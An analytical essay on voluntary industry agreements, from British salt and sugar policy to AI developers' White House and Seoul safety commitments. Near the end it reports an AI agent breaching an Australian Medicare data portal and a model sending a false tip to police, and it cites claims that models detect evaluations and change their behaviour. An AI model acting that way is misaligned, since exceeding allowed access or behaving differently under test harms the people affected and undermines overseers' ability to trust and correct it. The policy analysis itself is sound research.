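Bryden and colleagues were somewhat more positive. They found that agreements were more likely to work if they had substantial sanctions, credible monitoring with publicity, or both. Some of the most effective were hardly voluntary, because companies had so much to lose by refusing to join or failing to comply. Britain's energy-tax rebate is one of their examples, although the later comparison with the full tax makes it look less successful than its high compliance rate suggested.

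The Japanese city of Kitakyushu put increasing pressure on companies that broke pollution agreements. It warned a company after the first violation and publicly announced a repeat violation. A serious violation could make it harder for the company to renew its licence or expand. About 80 city officials worked on the agreements, a number few voluntary programmes have matched, and some of them visited factories to check compliance.

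Companies could easily ignore agreements that nobody enforced, and might not know about them. In one Italian province, local industry associations had signed an agreement on behalf of their members, but only 22% of businesses had heard of it.

Clear targets were also less useful if they covered too little. When American credit card companies agreed to stop processing illegal online cigarette sales, more sellers began to offer other ways to pay, such as personal cheques. The agreement still reduced visits to the main cigarette websites. In South Africa, tobacco companies agreed to stop advertising on television and then advertised much more on radio, which reached more people. South African banks and insurers had a target for appointing black senior managers, and some businesses met it by giving people the title without real power to make decisions.

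Britain's chemical industry signed an energy agreement with independent checks in 1997, and nearly 93% of sites supplied data. But the target was measured from 1990, and the industry was already halfway to it when it signed. It had also made the same promise under a European programme. The monitoring could accurately measure how much energy companies had saved, but not whether the agreement caused the savings.

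The review also includes successes without much pressure. Two Chinese companies met their energy targets in a pilot project that offered no significant rewards, which shows that a threat isn't always necessary. But the organisers had chosen companies that were already well managed and had a strong sense of social responsibility, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen in an entire industry.

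### From cases to conditions

The features that successful agreements share may not be what made them succeed.

The published cases aren't a random sample. Bryden and colleagues warn that researchers may have been more likely to evaluate agreements that were especially effective or especially ineffective. Many unremarkable failures are probably never published, partly because an agreement without clear targets or data gives researchers little to study. Bryden and colleagues describe Swedish and French agreements whose effects researchers couldn't determine for similar reasons. If weak agreements are missing from the evidence, the average result will look too good. The effect of monitoring could look too large or too small, depending on which unmonitored agreements researchers were able to judge.

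Some of the evidence may also be circular. Bryden and colleagues found that many evaluations of how agreements were run seemed to rest mainly on the evaluator's professional opinion, sometimes guided by a standard list of criteria such as the OECD's. That list includes clear targets, monitoring, sanctions and a credible threat. An evaluator who uses it will rate an agreement with these features more highly, whether or not pollution fell. Bryden and colleagues didn't assess the quality of individual studies, so their review can't separate such judgments from measured results.

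The comparative studies are also less independent of one another than they appear. Kerret and Tal took their accounts of the Belgian battery scheme and the German scrapped-car agreement from the same 2002 book, edited by De Clercq, as Bryden and colleagues did. De Clercq also worked on the comparison in Bracke's dissertation, and Kerret and Tal relied heavily on De Clercq's earlier work to choose their predictors. Agreement among these reviews may therefore partly reflect one group's reading of a small set of cases.

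Even with perfect data, it would be hard to separate the effects of these conditions because they tend to occur together. Suppose that eight of ten agreements with both a credible threat and good monitoring succeed, but only two of ten with neither do. The threat alone might explain the difference, or the monitoring alone, or each might work only in combination with the other. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need agreements that had one condition but not the other. The European car makers' pledge comes close, since it had good measurement and a weak threat. It missed its target, but a single case isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

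It is also hard to tell when a threat has worked. Belgium never had to impose its tax on the batteries in the scheme. The industry may have collected batteries to avoid the tax, or it might have kept going without one once it had built the system. The outcome would look the same. When a government carries out its threat, as the EU did with cars, this proves that the threat was real but also that it failed to make the industry keep its promise. Researchers will therefore underestimate what threats can do if they count only those that governments carried out, and overestimate it if they credit every successful agreement to a threat.

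The most useful evidence comes from cases where the pressure changed while the agreement stayed in place. Danish companies could get a discount on a carbon tax if they signed an energy agreement. When the government reduced the discount and tightened the companies' obligations, fewer took part, and when it raised the discount again, more did. Because the country, the industries and most of the agreement stayed the same, this is good evidence that the discount affected whether companies joined. It doesn't show whether they also saved more energy.

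## Comparisons of the same goal under stronger and weaker threats

Britain and the European Union, like Denmark with its tax discount, have increased or reduced the pressure on an industry while keeping the goal much the same.

These comparisons give more direct evidence about threats than comparisons of members with outsiders, because results for a whole industry include a threat's effect on firms that never signed. It also matters less which firms chose to sign. The main weakness is that other things change over time too. Ministers leave office, and firms usually make the easiest improvements first, so progress may slow as a programme ages, whatever the government does.

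### Salt in British food

In 2003 Britain's Food Standards Agency, a regulator independent of ministers, set out to cut average salt intake from 9.5 grams a day to 6. Too much salt raises blood pressure, and much of the salt in British diets comes from processed food, so the agency needed manufacturers to change their recipes.

The agency published voluntary targets for 85 categories of food in 2006. According to MacGregor, He and Pombo-Rodrigues (2015), in *Food and the responsibility deal*, companies had four years to cut the salt in each category by roughly 10% to 20%. After two years the agency would review progress and set the next round of targets. It tracked the salt content of products and measured how much salt people ate by testing the urine of random samples of adults, which is the most reliable method. Ministers repeatedly threatened to make the targets compulsory if companies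 didn't comply.

As recipes changed, the salt in bread fell by 20% between 2001 and 2011. *Food Reformulation, Responsive Regulation, and “Regulatory Scaffolding”* reports cuts of 57% in breakfast cereals and 25% in sweet biscuits between 2004 and 2011. The agency also ran a public campaign, and the share of adults who said they were trying to eat less salt then rose from 34% to 43%.

In 2010 a new health secretary, Andrew Lansley, moved nutrition policy from the agency to his own department. The next year he launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal, in which companies signed pledges on food, alcohol, exercise and health at work. According to MacGregor and his co-authors, Lansley wanted to scrap the salt targets for 2012. He kept them after campaigners lobbied him, but he refused to set any for 2014 and let companies choose how to present their progress. In 2014 the department published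 new targets for 2017, but companies including Unilever, McDonald's and Kellogg's didn't publicly commit to the deal.

MacGregor chairs the campaign group that helped design the original targets, and his co-authors belong to or work for it, so they aren't neutral judges of what replaced those targets.

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at salt intake* collects scientists' replies to a 2019 study of the switch. The researchers found that between 2003 and 2010, average daily salt intake fell each year by 0.20 grams among men and 0.12 grams among women. From 2011 to 2014, the yearly fall was 0.11 grams among men and 0.07 grams among women. They assumed that the earlier decline would otherwise have continued in a straight line, and estimated that the slowdown would cause about 26,000 extra cases of heart disease and stroke between 2019 and 2025. When they assumed instead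 that the decline would have levelled off gradually, the estimate dropped to 14,000.

Alun Hughes, a physiologist at University College London, replied that the straight line was plausible but impossible to verify. Tom Sanders, a nutritionist at King's College London, suggested that salt reduction had stalled partly because many people dislike the taste of unsalted food. If he is right, progress would have slowed under any policy.

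Official figures raise a harder problem, which is that the decline may have stopped before the Responsibility Deal began. Ashford, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *National Diet and Nutrition Survey*, analysed the urine surveys from 2005 on. The largest ones gave these results:

| Survey | Policy at the time | Typical salt intake (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 2005/06 | Agency programme | 8.1 g a day |
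| 2008/09 | Agency programme | 7.5 g |
| 2011/12 | Responsibility Deal | 7.7 g |
| 2014 | Responsibility Deal | 7.2 g |
| 2018/19 | After the deal had ended | 7.5 g |

The only statistically significant change from one survey to the next came between 2005/06 and 2008/09, and the trend after that was flat. The 2019 study had only three surveys from before the deal, the last in 2008. It fitted a single straight line to that whole period, so it couldn't detect a stall that began in 2009.

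Other researchers date the turning point later. An analysis reported by Queen Mary University of London found that intake fell from 9.38 grams in 2003 to 7.58 in 2014, then rose to 8.39 by 2018. This would fit a delayed effect, since companies were still working towards the agency's 2012 targets when the deal began. But Ashford and colleagues found no statistically significant change between 2014 and 2018/19, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

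The threat, the targets and the monitoring all weakened at about the same time, and the public campaign had ended in 2009, so the salt figures can't show which change mattered most. The best-documented problem is the gap in the targets, which left companies that had already met their 2012 targets with nothing further to aim for. But restoring the targets wasn't enough. By 2017, companies had met just over half of the targets for the average salt content of food eaten at home, and people's intake still hadn't fallen measurably. MacGregor and his co-authors say many of the new targets were less strict than the department had first suggested.

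### Warnings on alcohol labels

The Responsibility Deal also took over an agreement on alcohol labels that was already going badly. In 2007 drinks companies had agreed to print five pieces of information on bottles and cans, including the units of alcohol and a warning for pregnant women. The government expected most labels to comply by the end of 2008, according to Alcohol Reports (2010).

Independent surveys soon showed the industry was far behind. The Independent's *Drinks industry under pressure over health warnings* reports that 6% of labels met the full standard in 2008 and 15% in the next survey, in April 2009. The government's report forecast that only 19% would do so by the end of 2010. The standard was clear and the monitoring was good, so neither can explain the failure. Companies had little to lose by waiting. Some supermarkets, cider makers and large brewers still made much more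 progress than the rest.

In February 2010 the public health minister, Gillian Merron, called progress "very disappointing", and the government said explicitly that it might make the labels compulsory (BeverageDaily, *UK threatens mandatory alcohol labelling*, 2010). The government then consulted on whether to leave the agreement alone, strengthen it or pass a law.

Bryden and colleagues report that the vast majority of respondents wanted a law if progress remained slow. The Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments doubted that a renewed agreement would be credible, but England preferred one. All four governments saw advantages in having the same labels across the United Kingdom, so the other three accepted another voluntary scheme, though Wales reserved the right to legislate later. By then a general election had removed the ministers who had made the threat.

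The threat may still have had some effect. Decanter's *Compulsory health warnings ‘unlikely’* quotes the head of a wine trade association as saying the government was likely to keep labelling voluntary because 81% of suppliers had committed to the scheme. In the renewed agreement, companies promised that more than 80% of products on the shelf would have the right labels by December 2013. But *Public-private partnerships and the politics of alcohol policy in England* lists only three required elements in this pledge: units, official drinking guidelines and a pregnancy warning, so the 80% target isn't directly comparable with the earlier 15%. Six health organisations refused to sign the wider alcohol deal, partly because it was unclear what would happen if companies broke their promises.

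The case resembles Glachant's model of promises that a firm can break, in which signing is enough to delay legislation. The four governments knew the industry had missed its first deadline by a wide margin but still postponed legislation in exchange for a new promise.

Drinks companies later used voluntary labelling to oppose other rules. *Alcohol free* reports that the Portman Group, an industry body, found calorie information on 47% of alcoholic drinks in 2021. The group said this showed that voluntary efforts were working, and its chief executive asked the government to drop compulsory labels from a planned consultation. A voluntary agreement can weaken the case for a law even when about half of an industry's products do not comply.

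### Sugar in food and soft drinks

In 2016 the British government asked food companies to cut sugar by 20% by 2020 in the products that contribute most to children's sugar intake. In March of that year it also announced a levy on soft drinks, to begin in April 2018.

According to *The Untapped Power of Soda Taxes*, producers and importers would pay a levy of 18 pence a litre on drinks with more than 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres, and 24 pence a litre on those with more than 8 grams. The tax on a 330-millilitre can with 10 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres would be about 8 pence. If the maker cut the sugar to below 5 grams per 100 millilitres, it would pay no tax.

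The final official assessment, the UK government's *Sugar reduction* (2022), covers both policies as well as several groups of drinks that were exempt from the levy:

| Products | Policy | Voluntary goal | Change in average sugar content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft drinks covered by the levy | Tax | – | −46% (2015–2020) |
| Packaged milk-based drinks | Voluntary | −20% by 2021 | −29.7% (2017–2020) |
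| Packaged blended juices | Voluntary | −5% by 2021 | −2.8% (2017–2020) |
| Food bought to eat at home | Voluntary | −20% by 2020 | −3.5% (2015–2020) |
| Food from cafés, restaurants and takeaways | Voluntary | −20% by 2020 | −0.2% (2017–2020) |

Sales of drinks covered by the levy rose by 21%, but the total sugar sold in them fell by about a third because each litre contained much less sugar. The total sugar sold in foods covered by the voluntary programme rose by 7%. Some of that rise came from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when people ate more at home.

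Much of the reduction in drinks' sugar content came before anyone had paid the tax. The threat was highly credible because the tax had a fixed rate and starting date. *Labelling changes in response to a tax on sugar-sweetened beverages* compared samples of fizzy drinks from 2014 and 2018. The share with at least 8 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres fell from 71% to 18%. Only two retailers, Tesco and Asda, had publicly announced plans to reduce sugar gradually before the government announced the levy, and many companies did so afterwards.

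*The impact of the UK soft drink industry levy* tracked the drinks on sale at one large supermarket from November 2017 to March 2020, using exempt drinks as a comparison. The share of eligible drinks below the 5-gram threshold also jumped by eight percentage points when the levy took effect in April 2018, and it continued to rise slowly. The study began too late to capture what companies did just after the announcement, so it measures only part of the levy's effect.

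The threat behind the voluntary programme was much vaguer. In October 2020, Public Health England (2020) said the government was "committed to further action if progress is not made", but did not name a law or a date. The campaign group Action on Sugar complained that two years after the programme ended, the health department still hadn't taken further action.

The most obvious difference between the two groups is that only the soft drinks companies had to pay if they did nothing. Differences in monitoring or a lack of clear targets don't explain the gap well, because the government measured sugar in both groups of products and a 20% cut by 2020 is easy to understand. The 20% goal was less useful for holding individual companies to account, however, since it applied to average sugar levels across the industry, while the levy applied to every drink.

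However, comparing 46% with 3.5% greatly overstates what the levy achieved, because sugar is easier to remove from drinks than from many foods. A drinks company can replace sugar with sweeteners, but in a biscuit or a chocolate bar sugar also provides bulk and texture. A difference in the threat can't explain why, under the same voluntary programme, sugar content fell by 14.9% in breakfast cereals and 13.5% in yogurts but only 0.9% in chocolate.

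Milk-based drinks are a fairer comparison. Their makers beat their 20% goal a year early without a tax, although the official figure counts only added sugar and starts two years later than the figure for soft drinks. The makers may have feared that the government would extend the levy to their products. They could also use recipes and sweeteners from companies that were already changing their drinks.

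Each policy may also have made the other more effective. Gressier, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Supply- and demand-side drivers of the change in the sugar density*, treat them as parts of one programme that made the public more aware of sugar. Shoppers' choices also affect the averages. Sweet spreads appeared to improve by 10%, largely because people bought more peanut butter, which has less sugar than jam or chocolate spread. Despite these complications, the drinks levy is the strongest evidence among these cases that firms respond to a definite cost. Because the levy was certain, it is weaker evidence about threats that a government might not carry out.

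### European codes for online platforms

The European Union has moved in the opposite direction from Britain's salt policy, giving legal backing to codes that began as voluntary. In 2016 large online platforms agreed a code with the European Commission, promising to review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. Others joined later, including TikTok in 2020 and LinkedIn in 2021.

In January 2025 the European Commission brought a revised code of conduct into the framework of the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. Signing is still voluntary, but the Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) explains that independent auditors must now check every year whether the largest signatories keep their commitments. The code is also a benchmark for judging whether those platforms manage risks as the law requires, an approach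 that resembles the EU's code for general-purpose AI.

The Commission tests the promise by having specialist organisations report posts and record what happens. In the first test of the revised code, in November and December 2025, 41 organisations sent 3,356 reports. Overall, platforms reviewed 57.7% of the reports within 24 hours, against a target of at least 50%, and removed 60.6% of the posts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* (2026).

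Results differed widely between platforms. INACH's *Monitoring Report 2026* (2026), from the network of anti-hate organisations that coordinated the test, analyses more than 2,000 cases:

| Platform | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed after a report from an ordinary user account |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 82% | 39% |
| TikTok | 77% | 62% |
| Facebook | 72% | 60% |
| X | 55% | 53% |
| YouTube | 20% | 27% |

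By these figures YouTube fell far short of the target, although the Commission concluded that the platforms had kept their commitment. The discrepancy may partly reflect disagreement over which reports should count. Every platform in the test except X disputed a significant share of the cases or classed them as errors, and many of the errors seem to have come from organisations using the wrong reporting channel.

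It's unclear whether legal backing improved the platforms' performance. *Online Hate Moderation* (Szczepanski, 2026) compares the 60.6% removed in 2025 with roughly 64% in 2022, which suggests a slight decline. But INACH found that removals, feedback and review times were considerably better than a year earlier. The Commission warns that the test's method has changed too much for comparison with earlier rounds. INACH also notes that more LGBTQ+ organisations took part than the year before, which may have changed the kinds of posts reported.

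Any effect of the law would also have built up over several years instead of starting in January 2025, because the Digital Services Act already applied to the largest platforms before the revised code became part of its framework. Those platforms therefore had reason to improve their procedures earlier.

Removal rates are an imperfect measure of success. Platforms promised to review reports and act on illegal posts, not to delete everything reported. A lower rate could mean that they ignored more hate speech or received more reports about lawful posts. Some platforms also made posts less visible or blocked them only in certain countries, so people elsewhere could still see them. Some failures had little to do with willingness to comply. For example, INACH reports that platforms took down no text or video in Maltese, a language for which many of them lack data.

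The disinformation code followed a similar path when it became part of the Digital Services Act's framework on 1 July 2025. According to the European Commission, the largest platforms and search engines that signed it must now be independently audited every year. They also report every six months on what they have done, while signatories that aren't platforms report once a year.

Audits should make it harder for a company to exaggerate its efforts. But a platform can report more labels on false posts because it has become more careful or because it has more false posts to label. To judge whether legal backing reduced disinformation, researchers would need to know how much of it users saw before and after July 2025, and they can't learn that from reports about a platform's own actions.

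## What AI developers promised and what they have done

Most of the evidence on AI developers' safety promises also comes from the companies' own accounts. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further promises to the British and South Korean governments. Nine of them had also made the White House commitments.

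### The White House commitments of 2023

The September 2023 text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, is about three pages long. It covers these subjects:

| Subject | Most specific promise | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) | Test major new models inside the company and with independent experts | How much testing, and what result should stop a release |
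| Information sharing | Join a forum on safety standards | What to report, and how soon |
| Model weights | Limit staff access and look for insider threats | Who checks |
| Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes for finding them | Which flaws must qualify |
| AI-generated images and sound | Develop watermarks or records of origin | By when |
| Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model | By when, and in how much detail |
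| Research on risks to society | Support safety teams, privacy and child protection | What counts as enough |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support AI research on problems such as cancer | How much support |

None of the eight commitments has a deadline, a numerical target or an outside body to check it. Some are still fairly easy to check, such as whether a company offers a bounty. It's much harder for outsiders to tell whether a company protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let a thief run it.

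Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only powerful new ones. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then on the market. The September version applied to models more powerful than the company's own best existing model. This change extended the commitments to companies that trailed the leaders, whose new models might never have qualified under the earlier wording.

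It's unclear whether a company's "current" best model means its best in 2023 or its best at the time of each release. If it means the best in 2023, the commitment covers nearly every major model of 2026. If it means the best at the time of release, a company can release a slightly weaker model to millions of people without having to provide a report. In April 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying that it wasn't a frontier model.

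The lack of deadlines also matters. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short report on the model's abilities and safety about three weeks later. Google said the delay was because the first release was experimental. Critics could reasonably call the report late, but they couldn't point to a date that Google had missed.

The companies intended their White House commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". Such regulations would end the commitments whether or not the companies had kept them, and the text contains no sanction for a company that breaks one. Under the Belgian battery agreement, by contrast, a tax would have followed if the industry had missed its targets.

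### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release, but set no firm date. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided that access.

The Seoul text did include a deadline. Each company had to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy for managing severe risks, by the next AI summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents. Its eight numbered commitments require companies to:

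- assess the risks of a model before releasing it and, "as appropriate", before and during training (I)
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable (II)
- explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if they can't, which in the extreme means not developing or deploying the model at all (III and IV)
- keep improving their methods, and give people the responsibility and resources to carry them out (V and VI)
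- be open about all this, unless openness would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to its benefit, and explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all" (VII and VIII).

The promise not to deploy a dangerous model is the strongest in either text. The text requires that people be able to assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, which should make the promise possible to check. But each company chooses its own thresholds, tests its own models and judges its own safeguards. Home governments may advise on the thresholds "as appropriate", but no outside body has a right to inspect the results. American electricity companies also set their own goals under Climate Challenge, with no detectable effect on their emissions.

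Companies may also change their approach later, as long as they announce the change and give their reasons.

### Scores for the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight American commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They ignored leaks and press reports and looked for answers only in what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

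The average score was about 52%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. Results also varied widely between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-generated images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
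| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% |

The 92% is misleading because half the companies didn't make models that produce images or sound, so they mostly passed automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

Eleven companies, including the data company Palantir, scored zero on securing model weights. However, a table in the paper gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average from 17% to 23%. Companies have a good reason to say little about security, since details could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each scored 67%, so it seems possible to publish something useful without revealing too much.

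Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for all the risks listed in the commitments. They were also the only two credited with sharing information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

### What the scores leave out

Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, which may be less than they did. The commitments require companies to publish reports on new models and describe their red-teaming, but mostly don't require public evidence on other subjects. A company that protected its model weights well but disclosed nothing about it could score zero on weight security.

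The scores can also be too high, because the researchers gave credit for a constructive step even if a company's other conduct conflicted with the commitment. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The scores also can't show whether signing led companies to do more than they would have done anyway, because nobody had scored them the same way before they signed. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 conditions, but it may have already met some of them before it signed. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which they may have done without the commitments because it also advertises their models.

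Comparing companies doesn't solve this problem. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed that September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better. The 33/50 programme had the same selection problem.

Vague wording also makes it hard for evaluators to agree. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, reports the views of Zach Stein-Perlman, who assessed companies for the tracker AI Lab Watch. He said OpenAI had broken its commitment because its bounty programme excluded problems with its models. He thought Google, Microsoft and Meta had technically complied, even though their programmes excluded jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards.

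Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI and Microsoft full marks on the same commitment at the end of 2024. OpenAI may have improved its programme by then, but the commitment is also worded loosely enough that assessors could reach different verdicts.

A similar dispute arose over self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself. The White House text lists it among the risks to consider, but Microsoft and Meta didn't appear to test for it. Meta told Transformer that it did test for the ability to carry out cyberattacks autonomously, which might come before self-replication.

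### Who published a safety framework

Four more companies joined the 16 that originally made the Seoul commitments, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, compiled after the Seoul deadline, lists frameworks from 12 of these 20 companies. Six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a policy on AI that runs on its devices.

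The deadline probably influenced some companies. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42. The fact that so many companies published at once is better evidence than anything in the White House scores that commitments led companies to do something they would not have done otherwise, although it shows an effect on documents rather than on safety. Anthropic's framework dates from September 2023, before the Seoul commitments, so they can't explain it.

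Some companies did only part of what they had promised. xAI had only a draft framework at the deadline and published the full version in August 2025. In February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), which tracks whether companies keep their commitments, concluded that most of the original signatories had not fully kept the promise. Its examples include Meta and xAI, which had published frameworks, and Mistral, which had not. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework in mid-2026.

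### How strong the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's scored lowest, at 8%. The median score was 18%.

These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the older industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. So companies could have made much stronger promises in 2025, at least in writing.

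The thresholds were particularly weak. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold defined this way, though the Seoul text requires that this be possible. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

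Stelling and colleagues assessed companies' written promises, not whether the companies kept them. They conclude that the frameworks may be more useful to companies for their own planning than to outsiders for holding companies to account.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers conduct as well as promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence available up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

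The reviewers found that almost no company had an independent review of its safety tests. Some paid their outside testers, and others disclosed little about whether testers could publish freely. OpenAI told the institute that outsiders tested its model only after it had been widely used inside the company. Outside testing this late can still protect the public, but it can't prevent harm from the model's earlier use inside the company.

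Two years after Seoul, only Anthropic and Meta described their frameworks as substantially implemented. The institute couldn't verify these or other claims by companies. The experts also chose how much weight to give each indicator, so the grades depend heavily on their judgment. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalised companies like itself that let customers download and adapt their models.

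### When companies rewrite their own policies

Companies can easily change a framework, because they wrote it themselves. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the first from September 2023 and five from 2026. Some revision is desirable, since a company may find that a test doesn't work or that it had missed a risk.

But some revisions weakened or removed important promises. The Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced binding promises with recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to following on its own. OpenAI's revised framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do.

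In their revised policies, the companies cite competition as the reason for the changes. A company that pauses alone may lose customers and staff while a less careful rival builds the same technology. In 2025, Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance, made after employee protests in 2018. Wildeford reports that Google also cited competition, along with a complex geopolitical landscape.

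This is a reasonable argument against pausing alone. A pledge to pause if all the other leading companies do so might work better. In the laboratory experiments by McEvoy and colleagues, groups produced far more when an agreement took effect only if everyone joined.

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support for some kind of joint pause, but the Future of Life Institute found that the proposals didn't define what would trigger it, what would end it or who would decide. Without those terms, a company can support a joint pause without ever having to join one. The students' agreement, by contrast, had a fixed rule for when it began.

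The companies' reasons are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul text, whose promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for what competitors do. Under the text, companies may revise their approach only if they explain the change publicly, but Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened promises without a clear justification.

### Incidents that authorities learned of late

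Close monitoring should reveal a failure soon after it happens. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

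The direct harm seems to have been small in both cases. Australia's prime minister called the breach's direct effects minor, and the false tip ended up as spam. But the authorities would have had to wait just as long if the consequences had been worse and nobody else had noticed.

Neither delay clearly broke the White House commitments, in which companies promised only to "work toward" sharing information about risks. In spring 2026, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body, although California and the EU already had rules on reporting some serious incidents. In its framework, Google DeepMind said only that it "aims" to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no commitment from xAI or Mistral.

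A government can buy bread and measure its salt without the baker's help, but it can't easily see what an AI agent is doing on a company's computers. A legal deadline might help if a company knows about an incident and doesn't report it. If the company hasn't noticed the incident, as seems to have been the case for part of the time in Philadelphia, it also needs better records and someone to check them.

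Sharing information within the industry doesn't fill this gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to tell one another about certain threats and dangerous capabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had shared such information, but it didn't name the companies involved or describe the types of incidents.

### Measuring safety without a common unit

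Defenders of the AI commitments can fairly object that safety has no common unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which allows emissions from power stations and cars to be added together. Nobody can add up the risks of a cyberattack, a biological weapon and a false tip to the police in the same way. The worst outcomes may also be so rare that a year without one is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

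Anthropic received 80% from Wang and colleagues for public evidence of compliance, 34% from Stelling and colleagues for the strength of its written policy, and a C+ from the Future of Life Institute for its overall conduct as judged by experts. These scores are compatible because they measure different things, but a government couldn't use them to set a shared target and track progress towards it, as it does with grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre.

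Testers can measure narrower kinds of safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It includes tests of whether models still refuse when someone tries to get around their refusals. The index gives companies a clear result to improve, but it covers only one type of failure. An agent that refuses every harmful request can still do damage while carrying out an ordinary task. Artificial Analysis describes the index as a first step.

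Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent AI models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to their weights and training records doesn't solve this problem. Official tests of European cars had a related weakness, but regulators could measure a car's exhaust on the road, whereas it is often unclear what to measure in an AI model.

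All this helps explain why the AI commitments have no numerical safety targets, but not why they lack deadlines and outside checks, which don't require a way to quantify safety. An auditor could check whether independent experts tested a model before its release, whether the company published a report on the day of release, and how long the company took to tell the government about an incident.

Checking whether a company follows such practices doesn't show whether they improve safety. Responsible Care's management practices didn't make its American members cut pollution faster than other firms. An AI developer could likewise complete every required test and still release a dangerous model, particularly if no test result would require it to stop. But outsiders can't find out whether promised practices work unless they can tell whether the company has carried them out.

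### Trying out practices before making them law

Another defence is that voluntary commitments let companies try out practices before governments make them compulsory. Wildeford compares this with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards that later became the basis for federal rules. A law written too early might require the wrong tests or block useful products. Courts could also use common industry practice to decide whether a company had been negligent, so a voluntary standard may have some legal effect without a new law.

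Safety frameworks partly support this. They began as company policies. Stelling and colleagues note that both California and the EU now refer to them in their rules. Legislators had existing documents to work from and could see that even competing companies could produce them.

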